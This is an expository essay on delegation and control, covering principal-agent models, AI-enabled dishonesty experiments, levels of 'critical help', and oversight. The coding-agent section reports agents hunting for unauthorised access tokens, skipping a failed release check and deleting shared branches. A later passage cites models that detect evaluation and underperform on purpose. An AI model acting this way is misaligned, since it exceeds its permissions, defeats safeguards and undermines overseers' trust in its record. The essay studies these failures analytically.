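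*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) works out how much trust is needed to leave every decision to a delegate. In its basic model, the delegate has the same payoffs as the delegator but may hold different beliefs, and it picks whichever option has the highest expected payoff by its own beliefs. The delegator does at least as well by delegating as by choosing herself in every possible decision problem if and only if she "totally trusts" the delegate. This means that, for every quantity and every threshold, if she learned only that the delegate's estimate of the quantity was no lower than the threshold, her own estimate would be no lower than the threshold either. Ana would have to defer to Paolo in this way about train delays, the weather, her own career and everything else. Hardly anybody deserves that much trust, so the paper also gives weaker conditions for delegating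 in particular contexts. Under these, Ana needs to rely on Paolo's expectations only where they affect her journey.

### How much freedom to give a delegate with other aims

Economists have mostly studied a delegate who knows more than the delegator but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström laid the foundations in his 1978 thesis and a 1984 paper. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, credits him with showing that the delegate should get more discretion as his preferences come closer to the delegator's. In these models the delegator can't pay the delegate according to results. As Alonso and Matouschek describe the problem in *Optimal delegation* (2008), she can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the delegate picks the one he likes best.

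*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates Holmström's standard case, which fits Ana and Paolo quite well. Suppose a faster or more flexible ticket is worth some extra money. The right amount depends on Thursday's traffic and timetable, and as far as Ana knows, any sum from €0 to €100 is equally likely to be right. Paolo can find out the right sum, but he hates complaints and would always like to spend €10 more than that. Ana's loss is the square of the error, so overspending by €20 is four times as bad for her as overspending by €10.

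If Ana fixes the amount herself, her best choice is €50, and her average loss is 833. If she lets an informed Paolo choose freely, he overspends by €10 every time, and her loss is 100. She does slightly better by capping the amount at €90. Paolo will then spend exactly €90 whenever the right sum is between €80 and €100, which is also Ana's best guess for those days because the right sums average €90.

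The table shows how her average loss changes if Paolo wants to add a different amount, or if he discovers the right sum only half the time. When he doesn't discover it, he spends €50 plus the amount he wants to add.

| Extra that Paolo wants | Loss with a free hand, always informed | Loss with a free hand, informed half the time | Best cap if always informed | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
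| €10 | 100 | 517 | €90 | 87 |
| €20 | 400 | 817 | €80 | 293 |
| €30 | 900 | 1,317 | €70 | 540 |
| €50 | 2,500 | 2,917 | €50 | 833 |

The best cap falls as Paolo's aims diverge from Ana's. Once it reaches €50, his knowledge no longer helps her and she may as well fix the sum. If Paolo wants €b extra and has probability p of discovering the right sum, a free hand beats a fixed €50 when b² is less than 833 × p. Ana can therefore tolerate an excess of up to about €29 if he always finds out, but only about €9 if he finds out one time in ten.

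If Ana asks Paolo what the right sum is and then decides for herself, she has to discount his answer because he has a reason to exaggerate, and some of his information is lost. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. Keeping a veto also usually leaves the delegator worse off than full delegation, except when the conflict is extreme.

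So far Paolo's information has not depended on his freedom. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let the delegate decide how hard to look for it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right to decide but knows little will approve what her subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse, and the subordinate then has the real authority. If she keeps the formal authority, her payoff is

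E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B − the cost of her own search

B is the value to the superior of her favourite project, and E and e are the probabilities that she and the subordinate, respectively, become informed about the projects. The congruence c is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. The subordinate gets his favourite only when she is uninformed, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to investigate. If she gives him the right to decide, he investigates more, but she can no longer overrule him.

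Suppose that B is 100, E is 0.5, and delegating the decision raises e from 0.6 to 0.9. If we ignore search costs and assume that an uninformed subordinate follows her suggestion, delegation raises her payoff from 77 to 86 when c is 0.9 but lowers it from 71 to 68 when c is 0.7. The subordinate's better information is therefore a reason to delegate, but it is also partly a result of delegating.

The distinction between formal and real authority also complicates Ana's idea of asking for three options, because she keeps the right to choose but Paolo decides what she chooses from. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point about AI advisers, which can select the options and frame the trade-offs, and so steer the person who formally makes the choice.

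The rule that a better-informed delegate should get more freedom has exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann show that when aims differ by an intermediate amount, the delegator can do better with an amateur, meaning someone who can't distinguish some of the possible situations, than with an expert. Suppose the right sum is €0, €30, €60 or €90, each equally likely, and the assistant always wants to spend €36 more. When two permitted amounts suit him equally well, he picks the lower one. If he knows the right sum exactly, Ana's best list of permitted amounts is €18, €54 and €78, and her average loss is 342. If he knows only whether the right sum is in the lower or upper half, she can let him choose between €21 and €81, and her average loss falls to 261. Given those two amounts, an expert who knew that €30 was right would want to spend €66 and so choose €81. An amateur who knows only that the sum is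 €0 or €30 wants to spend €51 on average, which is equally far from both amounts, so he picks €21.

These lists also show that a simple cap isn't always best, because the delegator sometimes gains by forbidding compromises. In Anesi and Seidmann's example, a jury is unsure about a murder charge, and the judge tells the jurors to convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. This keeps them from settling on the lesser charge as a compromise.

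Recent work relaxes the assumption that the delegator knows exactly what she is dealing with. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider a delegator who is unsure of the delegate's preferences and wants the best worst-case outcome. Her uncertainty can justify giving the delegate more discretion, including permission for actions that would never be best for her. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives a rule with a default, a gap and a range of permitted decisions above the gap. Such a rule might let Paolo buy either the cheapest ticket for Ana or one that costs €40 to €80 more. Because he can't spend just a few euros extra, he leaves the default only when he has a strong reason, and then he can use what he knows to choose within the range. The rule limits both kinds of openness, since the gap restricts his freedom to decide whether to act and the range his freedom to decide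 how.

### Open goals and dishonest means

In the economic models, the delegator restricts the delegate because she suspects his aims. Open delegation can also suit a delegator who wants something she would rather not spell out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people profit by lying. Their first study had 597 participants in the United States. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

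One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and each of these groups instructed it in a different way:

- With explicit rules, participants stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training examples, they chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes.
- With a high-level goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

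About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with training examples and only 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 new participants followed the same procedure, except that those with a program could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever interface they had, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

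Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. A participant who writes a rule that changes a one to a six states the lie explicitly, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program.

Norman and Reed's logic describes this moral distance fairly exactly. The participant makes the program responsible for a result, a higher payment, and so shares responsibility for that result. Because no rule connects results with actions, the logic alone doesn't make the participant responsible for the false reports. That would take a causal premise, which is obvious here because false reports are the only way to earn more than the dice allow. The participant's deniability therefore depends on not thinking about something easy to work out. A real business goal, such as raising sales by 10%, can also be met honestly,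 so a manager who doesn't ask about the method has a better excuse.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of openness. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so about 14% of people turning it at random would have looked honest, which is close to the actual figure. The differences remained when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Still, an interface that displays "maximize profit" may suggest that profit is a legitimate aim. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules. Vagueness can't explain this fall, because the rules spell out every lie, so having something else make the report also seems to make lying easier.

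A third study suggests that the opportunity to be vague isn't enough to produce the dial's results. In it, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for human agents and for AI language models. Participants classified about 25% of their instructions as requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no clear evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. In a fourth study, on reporting income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans 85.0%.

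The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, the four language models carried out about 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40%, even though they lost money by refusing. Newer models have replaced all four, so the models' percentages may be out of date. The first two studies used simple algorithms, not language models, so their findings about how people delegate don't depend on any language model's behaviour.

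The researchers also tried adding messages to restrain the language models. In the die task, cheating was still the most common response in three of the four models after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction, changed this in all of them. The ban worked by closing the part of the task that the delegator had left open, but somebody had to foresee this form of cheating to write it.

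## Literal help, over-help and critical help

Paolo has to decide how to respond to Ana's instructions, however exactly she words them. Suppose she tells him to book the 7:10 to Milan. On Wednesday he reads that repair work will delay that train by two hours, so it will arrive after noon, while the 6:40 is running normally. He can book the 7:10 because she asked for it, or the 6:40 because it will get her to the meeting. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such responses levels of help and classify them by comparing what the delegate takes on with what the delegator handed over.

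Their 1999 paper defines five levels of help, from literal to hyper-critical. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), by Filippo Cantucci, Marco Marini and Falcone, lists two more, in which the delegate does less than the delegator asked.

| Level | Requested action | Requested result | What Paolo does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Done in part | Achieved in part | Books the 7:10, but only as far as Bologna |
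| Critical sub-help | Changed | Achieved in part | Books a coach to Bologna |
| Literal help | Done | Achieved | Books the 7:10 |
| Over-help | Done | Achieved, and more | Books the 7:10 and the return |
| Critical help | Changed | Achieved | Books the 6:40, because the 7:10 will be late |
| Critical over-help | Changed | Achieved, and more | Books the 6:40 and the return |
| Hyper-critical help | Not done | Given up, at least in part | Cancels the trip, because Ana is ill |

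"Critical" here means that the delegate changes the plan, so critical help isn't a higher degree of help than over-help. Paolo can change Ana's plan or keep to it, and either way he can achieve part of what she wanted, all of it, or more, which gives six of the seven levels. Hyper-critical help doesn't fit this pattern, because Paolo gives up the result to protect another interest of Ana's that she hadn't considered.

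This last condition is easy to overlook. If Ana knows she has a fever and has decided to travel anyway, she has already considered her health, and Paolo would be overruling her if he cancelled. But if she gave the instruction on Monday, fell ill on Wednesday and is now asleep, he may be protecting an interest that her request left out.

The level also depends on how Ana described the task and which result she cares about. If she had asked only to be in Milan by noon, Paolo could have chosen the train, and booking the 6:40 would count as literal help. Falcone and Castelfranchi define critical help as achieving the "relevant results" of the requested action by other means. Booking the 6:40 does this if Ana picked the 7:10 only to arrive by noon, but not if she picked it to rehearse with Marta, who will be on board. Paolo can't tell which reason she had from the words "book the 7:10".

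### What the delegate has to know

To give literal help, Paolo needs to understand the request and be able to carry it out. The other levels also require him to know something about Ana, and what he needs to know varies a good deal.

Sub-help requires the helper to know which parts of the result are useful on their own. A ticket only as far as Bologna helps Ana if she can buy the rest of the journey there, but leaves her worse off if she is stranded. Sub-help isn't always a sign of laziness. In the model that Cantucci, Marini and Falcone built for a robot, it happens when the robot tries to give literal help and fails but still achieves a sub-goal.

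*Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) describes over-help as fitting the delegated task into a larger plan. To book the return, Paolo has to know about trains and also about that plan: that Ana is coming back on Thursday, when the meeting ends, and that nobody else has booked a ticket.

To give critical help, Paolo needs to know why Ana chose the 7:10, what the alternatives are, and how each would affect the rest of her day. Taking the 6:40 means leaving home half an hour earlier, which may be impossible if she has a child to take to school. Hyper-critical help is the most demanding, because Paolo has to weigh a missed meeting against a risk to Ana's health as she would. He has little evidence of how she would weigh them, since by definition she didn't consider the matter when she made the request.

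In *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cantucci and Falcone argue that a helpful robot has to respect the user's most important goals and also protect other agents in the situation. For example, if Ana is the main speaker, cancelling her trip without warning the organisers may help her but do them serious harm.

A robot delegate has to infer most of the user's goals from a profile. It asks her a few questions, places her in a category, and attributes to her the goals that people in that category tend to have. This inference may be wrong about a particular user, and the robot can do more harm if it doesn't know how often it is wrong. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, therefore gave a robot a way to learn how far to trust its own reading of the user. They report that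 satisfaction with its performance stayed high even as they progressively degraded that ability. A human assistant also needs a sense of how often he is wrong. If Paolo has guessed Ana's wishes wrongly three times this month, he has good reason to go back to literal help or to ask.

### Conflicts between people who mean well

A delegate who always gave literal help would avoid many arguments but would often be less useful. The delegator's knowledge is limited, and Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways her request may fail to serve her. The 7:10 may be full, arrive too late to be of use, or cost so much that she can't afford the hotel. Or it may be adequate when another train would be better. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) therefore traces conflicts to inappropriate delegation as well as to the delegate's intelligence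 and initiative.

Strictly speaking, Paolo's action conflicts with Ana's goal whenever he does something other than what she asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to end quickly, since he is trying to help and she usually expects some initiative from him. They set aside cases in which he has misunderstood her or is pursuing his own interests. That leaves cases in which Ana knows what Paolo did, accepts that he meant well, and still objects.

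She may object that he has upset a part of her plan that he didn't know about. His switch to the 6:40 may spoil her rehearsal with Marta on the 7:10. If the organisers have already booked her return, the return ticket he buys as over-help will go unused.

Or Ana may disagree with Paolo about what his action will achieve. Paolo believes the 6:40 will get her to the meeting by noon. Ana has taken it before and believes it stops at a suburban station an hour from the building. She could be wrong, since the timetable may have changed, but each is acting sensibly on a different belief.

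Finally, Ana may think that rearranging her morning isn't Paolo's job. She may hold the change against him even if he is right about the trains and disturbs nobody's plans, although that would answer a complaint about results or coordination. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that such conflicts over role and status are especially serious in organisations and go beyond an analysis based on plans. This is a limit of the theory, because two assistants with identical knowledge of Ana's plan may have very different permission to change it.

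### When to act and when to ask

In the theory, that permission is called entitlement. A delegate is entitled to do something when the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be surprised by it, and both sides know this and know that the other knows it. Ana can entitle Paolo explicitly ("if there's a problem, put me on another train"), or they can reach the same understanding through months of working together.

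On this definition, being sure that he is right doesn't entitle Paolo to change the train, because entitlement has to be common knowledge and his confidence is private. Past approval is also a limited basis for entitlement. If Ana has thanked him for moving her to an earlier train, he can reasonably assume that he may do so again, but not that he may cancel a journey.

A delegate who isn't entitled to make a change can still propose it. In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi mention both proposing a different plan and carrying one out directly, but they give no rule for choosing between them. A delegate may have a lot of what they call meta-autonomy, the freedom to reopen negotiation, but little freedom to act. For example, Paolo might be allowed to question every instruction but not to change any of them.

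When the understanding between the two is unclear, a rough calculation helps. Let p be the probability that Ana would approve of the change, G what she gains from it if she would, and L what she loses from it if she wouldn't. Asking her lets her decide but causes some delay or annoyance, c.

acting without asking: p × G − (1 − p) × L

asking first: p × G − c

Paolo should ask whenever c is less than (1 − p) × L. If he is 90% sure she would approve and a wrong booking would waste €60, asking is worthwhile when it causes her less than €6 worth of trouble. A text message on Wednesday evening is surely less trouble than that, but a phone call at three in the morning probably isn't. If he can hold a seat on the 6:40 for free while keeping the 7:10, L is close to zero, and he can go ahead and tell her afterwards.

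G cancels out of the comparison, so the size of an improvement is no reason to skip the question, though a helper who has found a much better plan may feel otherwise. The exception is an improvement that would be lost in the time it takes to ask. If one seat is left on the 6:40, Ana may lose the whole benefit while the helper waits for an answer, and c has to include that loss. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone imagine an extreme case in which a visitor asks a museum robot only to show her a Picasso, but the robot detects that her heartbeat is abnormal and calls an ambulance. Few people would want it to wait for her permission.

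The calculation doesn't apply when Ana has already said no. If she has told Paolo never to change a booking, he doesn't have permission to change one, whatever his estimate of p.

Even a delegate who is entitled to give critical help has to report what he has done. Paolo agreed to book the 7:10, and Ana will go to the station for that train unless he tells her otherwise. If he books a different one and she doesn't hear about it in time, the change doesn't help her.

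### A museum robot that changes the request

Cantucci and Falcone used Nao, a small humanoid robot, as the assistant in a virtual museum to test how people react to critical help. In a pilot study, 26 participants told the robot their favourite artistic period, the periods that didn't interest them and how much detail they wanted. They knew the robot would choose the tour, but not that it might choose a period other than their favourite.

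The program started from the visitor's favourite period. If the museum's curators considered that period highly relevant, meaning original and influential, the robot offered it. Otherwise the program looked for a highly relevant period in the same broad category, so a visitor who asked for Impressionism might get Surrealism. If it found none, it tried a neighbouring category, and as a last resort it picked at random from the periods the visitor hadn't ruled out.

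Eleven participants got the period they had asked for, and 15 got a different one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction with the recommendation was 4.36 in the first group and 3 in the second. Cantucci and Falcone nevertheless describe 73.3% of the ratings for critical help as positive, a figure that includes four people who chose the midpoint. Seven of the 15 gave a rating above the midpoint and four gave one below it, and the average can be 3 only if at least three of those four chose the lowest score. Critical help seems to have suited about half of those who received it and left about a quarter very dissatisfied.

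The comparison between the groups is weak evidence, because the participants' tastes determined which kind of help they got. By design, critical help went only to people whose favourite period the curators rated lower. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, and they saw different pictures.

The robot's behaviour may also not count as critical help, depending on what the visitor wanted. If she asked for Impressionism because she wanted an enjoyable tour of modern art, seeing Surrealism still gave her the relevant result. If she wanted to see Impressionists, it didn't, and the robot's behaviour is closer to hyper-critical help. The robot was also mediating between the visitor's goals and those of the curators, who Cantucci and Falcone assume want to satisfy the visitor. A museum that wanted to draw people towards its most expensive exhibition could use the same program,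 and the conflict would then no longer be between people who mean well.

Cantucci, Marini and Falcone then ran a larger and better-controlled experiment, which they describe in *Redefining User Expectations* and *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (2024). They recruited 84 visitors at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition centre in Rome. Each visitor took two virtual tours, one with each kind of help, and the researchers varied the order.

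For literal help, the robot chose the most important works from the visitor's preferred period. For critical help, it also considered works from other periods, and it weighed each work's importance against how crowded its virtual room was. Visitors experienced the simulated crowds as visual noise that obscured some pictures and background noise that competed with the robot's descriptions. After each tour, visitors rated the tour, the robot's choice and how surprised they were.

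| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5, positive means pleasant) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

When the robot departed from their request, people liked the tour more but the robot's choice less. All three differences were statistically significant in the researchers' models. The researchers had expected critical help to do better on every measure. They attribute the lower rating of the robot's choice to the misunderstandings and doubts that unrequested help can cause.

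A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions. The researchers measured satisfaction with the robot's behaviour by asking visitors how satisfied they were with its choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed at the beginning". That is nearly the same as asking whether the robot did what they had asked, so literal help had an advantage. The pilot's question was worded similarly. Visitors may therefore have noticed that the robot departed from their request but not minded very much.

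*Redefining User Expectations* concludes that the benefit of critical help to the tour didn't depend on the order of the tours, but the follow-up tests found it only among visitors who received critical help first. Those who began with literal help rated the two tours about equally. Visitors may have been a little tired or bored by the second tour and rated it lower whatever it contained, which would increase the difference for those who started with critical help and hide it for the rest. If so, critical help raised ratings by about a third of a point for everybody. Alternatively, critical help may improve a tour only for people who have nothing to compare it with. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

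The robot learned how well visitors tolerated crowds by asking them, but it used the answer only when giving critical help. Literal help followed the visitor's stated preference about periods and ignored what she had said about crowds. Paolo would make a similar mistake if Ana told him that she hates changing trains and he booked a route with a change because her last message mentioned only the time. Some of the advantage of critical help may have come simply from paying attention to the whole request.

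Visitors' greater surprise suggests that they hadn't fully given the robot permission to depart from their request, since a delegator shouldn't be astonished when a delegate does something it was entitled to do. The surprise was pleasant, but a mistake would have wasted only a few minutes in front of a screen. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence that Ana would be equally pleased by a surprise on a platform at 6:40 in the morning.

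### Overeager coding agents

Coding agents can cause much more damage than a museum guide. Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such an agent's actions "overeager" when the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.

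Anthropic distinguishes this from three other causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach, instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, and an agent pursuing its own goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly set aside misunderstandings and self-interested delegates.

The company has adapted several examples from its internal incident log for publication, and they fit the levels of help quite closely. One agent was refused access to a service partway through a task. Instead of asking the user, it searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent tried to release some software, failed an automatic check, and repeated the command with an option that skipped the check. Both agents kept the user's goal and changed the means, as Paolo does when he books the 6:40. But Paolo picks another public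 train, while the first agent looked for access tokens that nobody had given it for the task.

Other cases began with a vague request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. It is hard to say whether these were over-help or bad attempts at literal help, because neither user had specified where the task ended.

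Anthropic's remedy includes a second AI model that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Its instructions set a stricter standard than that of Falcone and Castelfranchi, who assume that a delegate is normally entitled to offer deeper help. The reviewing model must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and must treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction to fix it.

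The stricter standard is reasonable for actions that can destroy other people's work, but Anthropic doesn't apply it to everything. The agent may edit files inside the user's project without this review, because the user can inspect the changes in the project's history. In the earlier calculation, L is small for an edit that the user can undo, so the inconvenience of asking matters. It hardly matters when L is enormous, as it is for a deleted database.

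To test the reviewing model, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused during a session or somebody had flagged afterwards. The model, then a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the failures that the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the model treated this as consent to a command that overwrites the project's history. It also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

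The model was better at recognising a risky action than at judging whether the user had agreed to it. The theory would predict this, because the danger of an action depends largely on the action itself, while entitlement to take it depends on an understanding between two parties. The 52 cases can't show how often coding agents overstep, because Anthropic selected them as examples of overeager behaviour and they include only actions that somebody noticed.

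Entitlement is even harder to judge when one agent delegates to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program is slow, and the agent decides to have a second agent delete some old data. The second agent gives literal help by following a clear instruction. Anyone who read only its conversation would think the deletion was authorised, although no human had asked for it. Anthropic therefore has the reviewing model check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the model can still compare it with the user's request.

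## What control consists of and who exercises it

Whoever the delegate is, control consists of feedback about the task and the ability to intervene in it. For example, Anthropic's reviewing model reads what a coding agent is about to do and can block it.

Suppose Ana asks Paolo to organise a workshop for 30 people. He has six weeks to book a room, buy the speakers' train tickets and order lunch, and in the second week he books a room with 20 seats. If Ana sees the booking but can't change anything, she can give the next workshop to somebody else, but this one will go ahead in a room that is too small. If she can change the booking but doesn't know about it, the mistake also stands. She could intervene without knowing what he has done, but she might then cancel something he got right.

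In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" only for the feedback. They define it as an action that checks whether another action has succeeded, or whether some state of the world holds. The wider definition fits a task in progress better, because it includes what Ana does about the room.

### Ways of getting feedback

Ana can observe Paolo's work, have him report on it, or inspect the results. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) discusses the drawbacks of observation and reports for a legislature that has delegated policy to a government agency. Observation takes up the time that delegating was supposed to save. The party writing a report knows the most about the work but may have reasons to leave things out. Results are harder to misrepresent, but if 30 people turn up to a room with 20 seats, Ana would find out only on the day.

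Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents, between monitoring outcomes and monitoring the process. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. The two works use "direct" differently. Lupia and McCubbins call monitoring direct when a legislature checks for itself, whereas Tomašev and colleagues call it direct when a delegator asks the delegate for a status update, and indirect when the delegator watches for changes in, say, a shared folder.

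A delegator can sometimes read the reasoning that an AI delegate writes down as it works. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this written reasoning doesn't always match the model's internal state. It is therefore safer to treat it as another report from the delegate than as direct observation of how it reasons.

A delegate may also have good reasons not to show its work, such as when it handles medical records. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the delegate prove it ran an agreed computation correctly without revealing the data. The proof covers only that computation, so the delegator still has to ask for the right one.

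A delegate can report at fixed times or at the end of each phase of the work. If Paolo reports every Friday and signs the contract for the room on a Monday, Ana hears of it four days later. If he reports at the end of each phase, just before he commits her to anything, she hears while she can still object. But if he gets stuck partway through a phase, she gets no report and may not realize anything is wrong, whereas a missing Friday report would warn her. Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, in which the delegation contract names a checkpoint, a deadline and a backup agent. If the delegate hasn't proved by the deadline that it has reached the checkpoint, the task passes to the backup automatically.

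### Five ways to intervene

Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory distinguishes five interventions, and Ana could use any of them when she learns about the room.

| Intervention | What Ana does |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Calls off the workshop |
| Substituting | Books a bigger room herself and leaves Paolo the tickets and the lunch |
| Correcting the task | Asks him for two sessions of 15 people instead of one for 30 |
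| Specifying the task more or less tightly | Names the hall he must book, or lifts the price limit that ruled out bigger rooms |
| Repairing | Keeps the room and has ten people join by video |

Which response makes sense depends on why Paolo booked a small room. If he misread the number, Ana only has to repeat it. If he could find nothing larger for the money she allowed, her instructions were too tight, so repeating the number is useless and she should give him more freedom. Control can therefore mean loosening instructions as well as tightening them. Feedback is much more useful when it reveals the cause of a problem than when it reveals only that there is one.

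There can be reason to intervene even when the delegate has made no mistake. Tomašev and colleagues list events on the delegator's side and in the world, such as a change of objective, a rise in costs or a more urgent task, as well as failures by the delegate, such as missing targets, overspending or failing to respond. The response they recommend depends mainly on whether the damage can be undone. If it can, the system may automatically hand the failed part to another agent. If it can't, and the task is critical, the system must stop at once or call in a human.

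Ana needs to know very little to order a stop, but stopping isn't always safe. If Paolo has cancelled the small room but not yet confirmed a large one, stopping him leaves her with no room. Intervening too readily also causes problems. Tomašev and colleagues foresee tasks passing repeatedly between barely qualified agents, each of which loses the job at the first sign of trouble, and they suggest waiting periods before a task can be reassigned again.

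### Who does the checking

When Ana delegates the workshop, she also has to settle, or leave unsettled, who will check that Paolo's actions have worked. Falcone and Castelfranchi give four possibilities:

- Ana keeps the checking for herself and looks at every booking.
- Paolo checks his own bookings.
- A third agent, such as Marta, checks them.
- Nobody does.

They add that the choice may be implicit in people's roles or in how they have worked together before. If the accounts department reviews every invoice, Ana has a third-party check on prices without asking for one. An implicit arrangement can also fail without anyone noticing. If Ana assumes that Paolo will confirm the number of seats, and he assumes that she read the contract he forwarded, they end up with the fourth arrangement while each thinks they have a different one.

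Even in the fourth arrangement, Paolo will notice and correct some slips as he works, but nobody has made him responsible for checking the result. If he had that responsibility, he would catch more slips, but not his own misunderstandings. If he mistakenly believes that 20 people are coming, he will count 20 chairs and find everything in order.

Marta doesn't share Paolo's misunderstanding, but she may have interests of her own. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a problem with each choice of overseer. Internal overseers are biased against the people the agency deals with, while external monitoring makes officials worry too much about a possible investigation.

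The person who checks may not be able to intervene. Marta can see that the room is too small, but if only Ana can authorise a new contract, Marta's discovery can't fix anything until Ana hears of it. Having nobody check is reasonable when a failure would do little harm, or would be so obvious that Ana would find out anyway.

### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) distinguishes two functions of control. Preventive control is meant to keep the delegate from making mistakes or breaking rules by letting it know that someone is watching. Corrective control is meant to keep a mistake or violation from doing damage once it has happened.

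Preventive control depends on what Paolo believes. If he thinks Ana reads every contract, he may take more care even if she never opens one, just as a driver may slow down for an empty speed-camera box. If she reads them all in secret, her reading prevents nothing. Corrective control depends on what Ana does and when, and it works just as well if Paolo doesn't know about it.

| | Paolo believes that Ana reads the contracts | Paolo doesn't believe it |
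|---|---|---|
| **Ana reads them in time to act** | Can prevent and correct | Can only correct |
| **Ana doesn't read them** | Can only prevent | Can do neither |

Prevention requires Paolo to believe that Ana is watching and to care what she would do if she found a mistake. Even then, watching doesn't always make people work better. The bluff in the bottom left cell is also fragile, because after two or three obvious errors without a word from Ana, Paolo will probably conclude that she isn't reading.

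A mistake can be corrected only if the time until the next check, plus the time needed to decide and act, is shorter than the time before the damage becomes final. Suppose the owners of the room refund a deposit if the booking is cancelled within 72 hours of signing. If Paolo signs on Monday and Ana checks on Friday, about 96 hours later, she has lost her deposit. If she checks every second day, she has at least 24 hours left to cancel. An audit a month after the workshop can't correct anything about that workshop, but it can still prevent carelessness if Paolo knows it's coming.

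A single arrangement can both encourage Paolo to be careful and let Ana catch his mistakes. If Paolo knows that Ana must approve every contract before he signs it, he has a reason to count the chairs, and she can count them again before any money is at risk. The two functions conflict over how much to tell him. He needs to know that she checks, but if he also knows that she checks only the contracts, he may neglect the train tickets. Telling him that she will check some of his work, without saying which part, preserves most of both effects.

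Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. If an AI delegate behaves differently when it believes it is being watched, a good record from those occasions is poor evidence about the rest of its work.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Ana can read every contract, or she can wait until somebody complains. The classic comparison of these methods is McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). The US Congress delegates a great deal to government agencies and seems to spend little time inspecting them, which some scholars took as proof that it had given up control. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that those scholars had looked only for "police patrols", in which Congress inspects agencies itself, and not for "fire alarms", in which it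 responds to complaints.

When it patrols, Congress itself looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. To set up alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency in court, and help in acting together. As Magazinnik summarises in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators who want re-election prefer alarms because other people pay for the monitoring, and legislators spend their own time only on matters that voters care about, for which they can then claim credit.

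Control by alarm, which relies on complaints, usually begins after somebody has suffered harm, so it corrects problems late. It can still prevent harm, because officials who expect complaints have a reason to avoid causing them. But it works only if the people who might complain can see the harm and want to report it truthfully.

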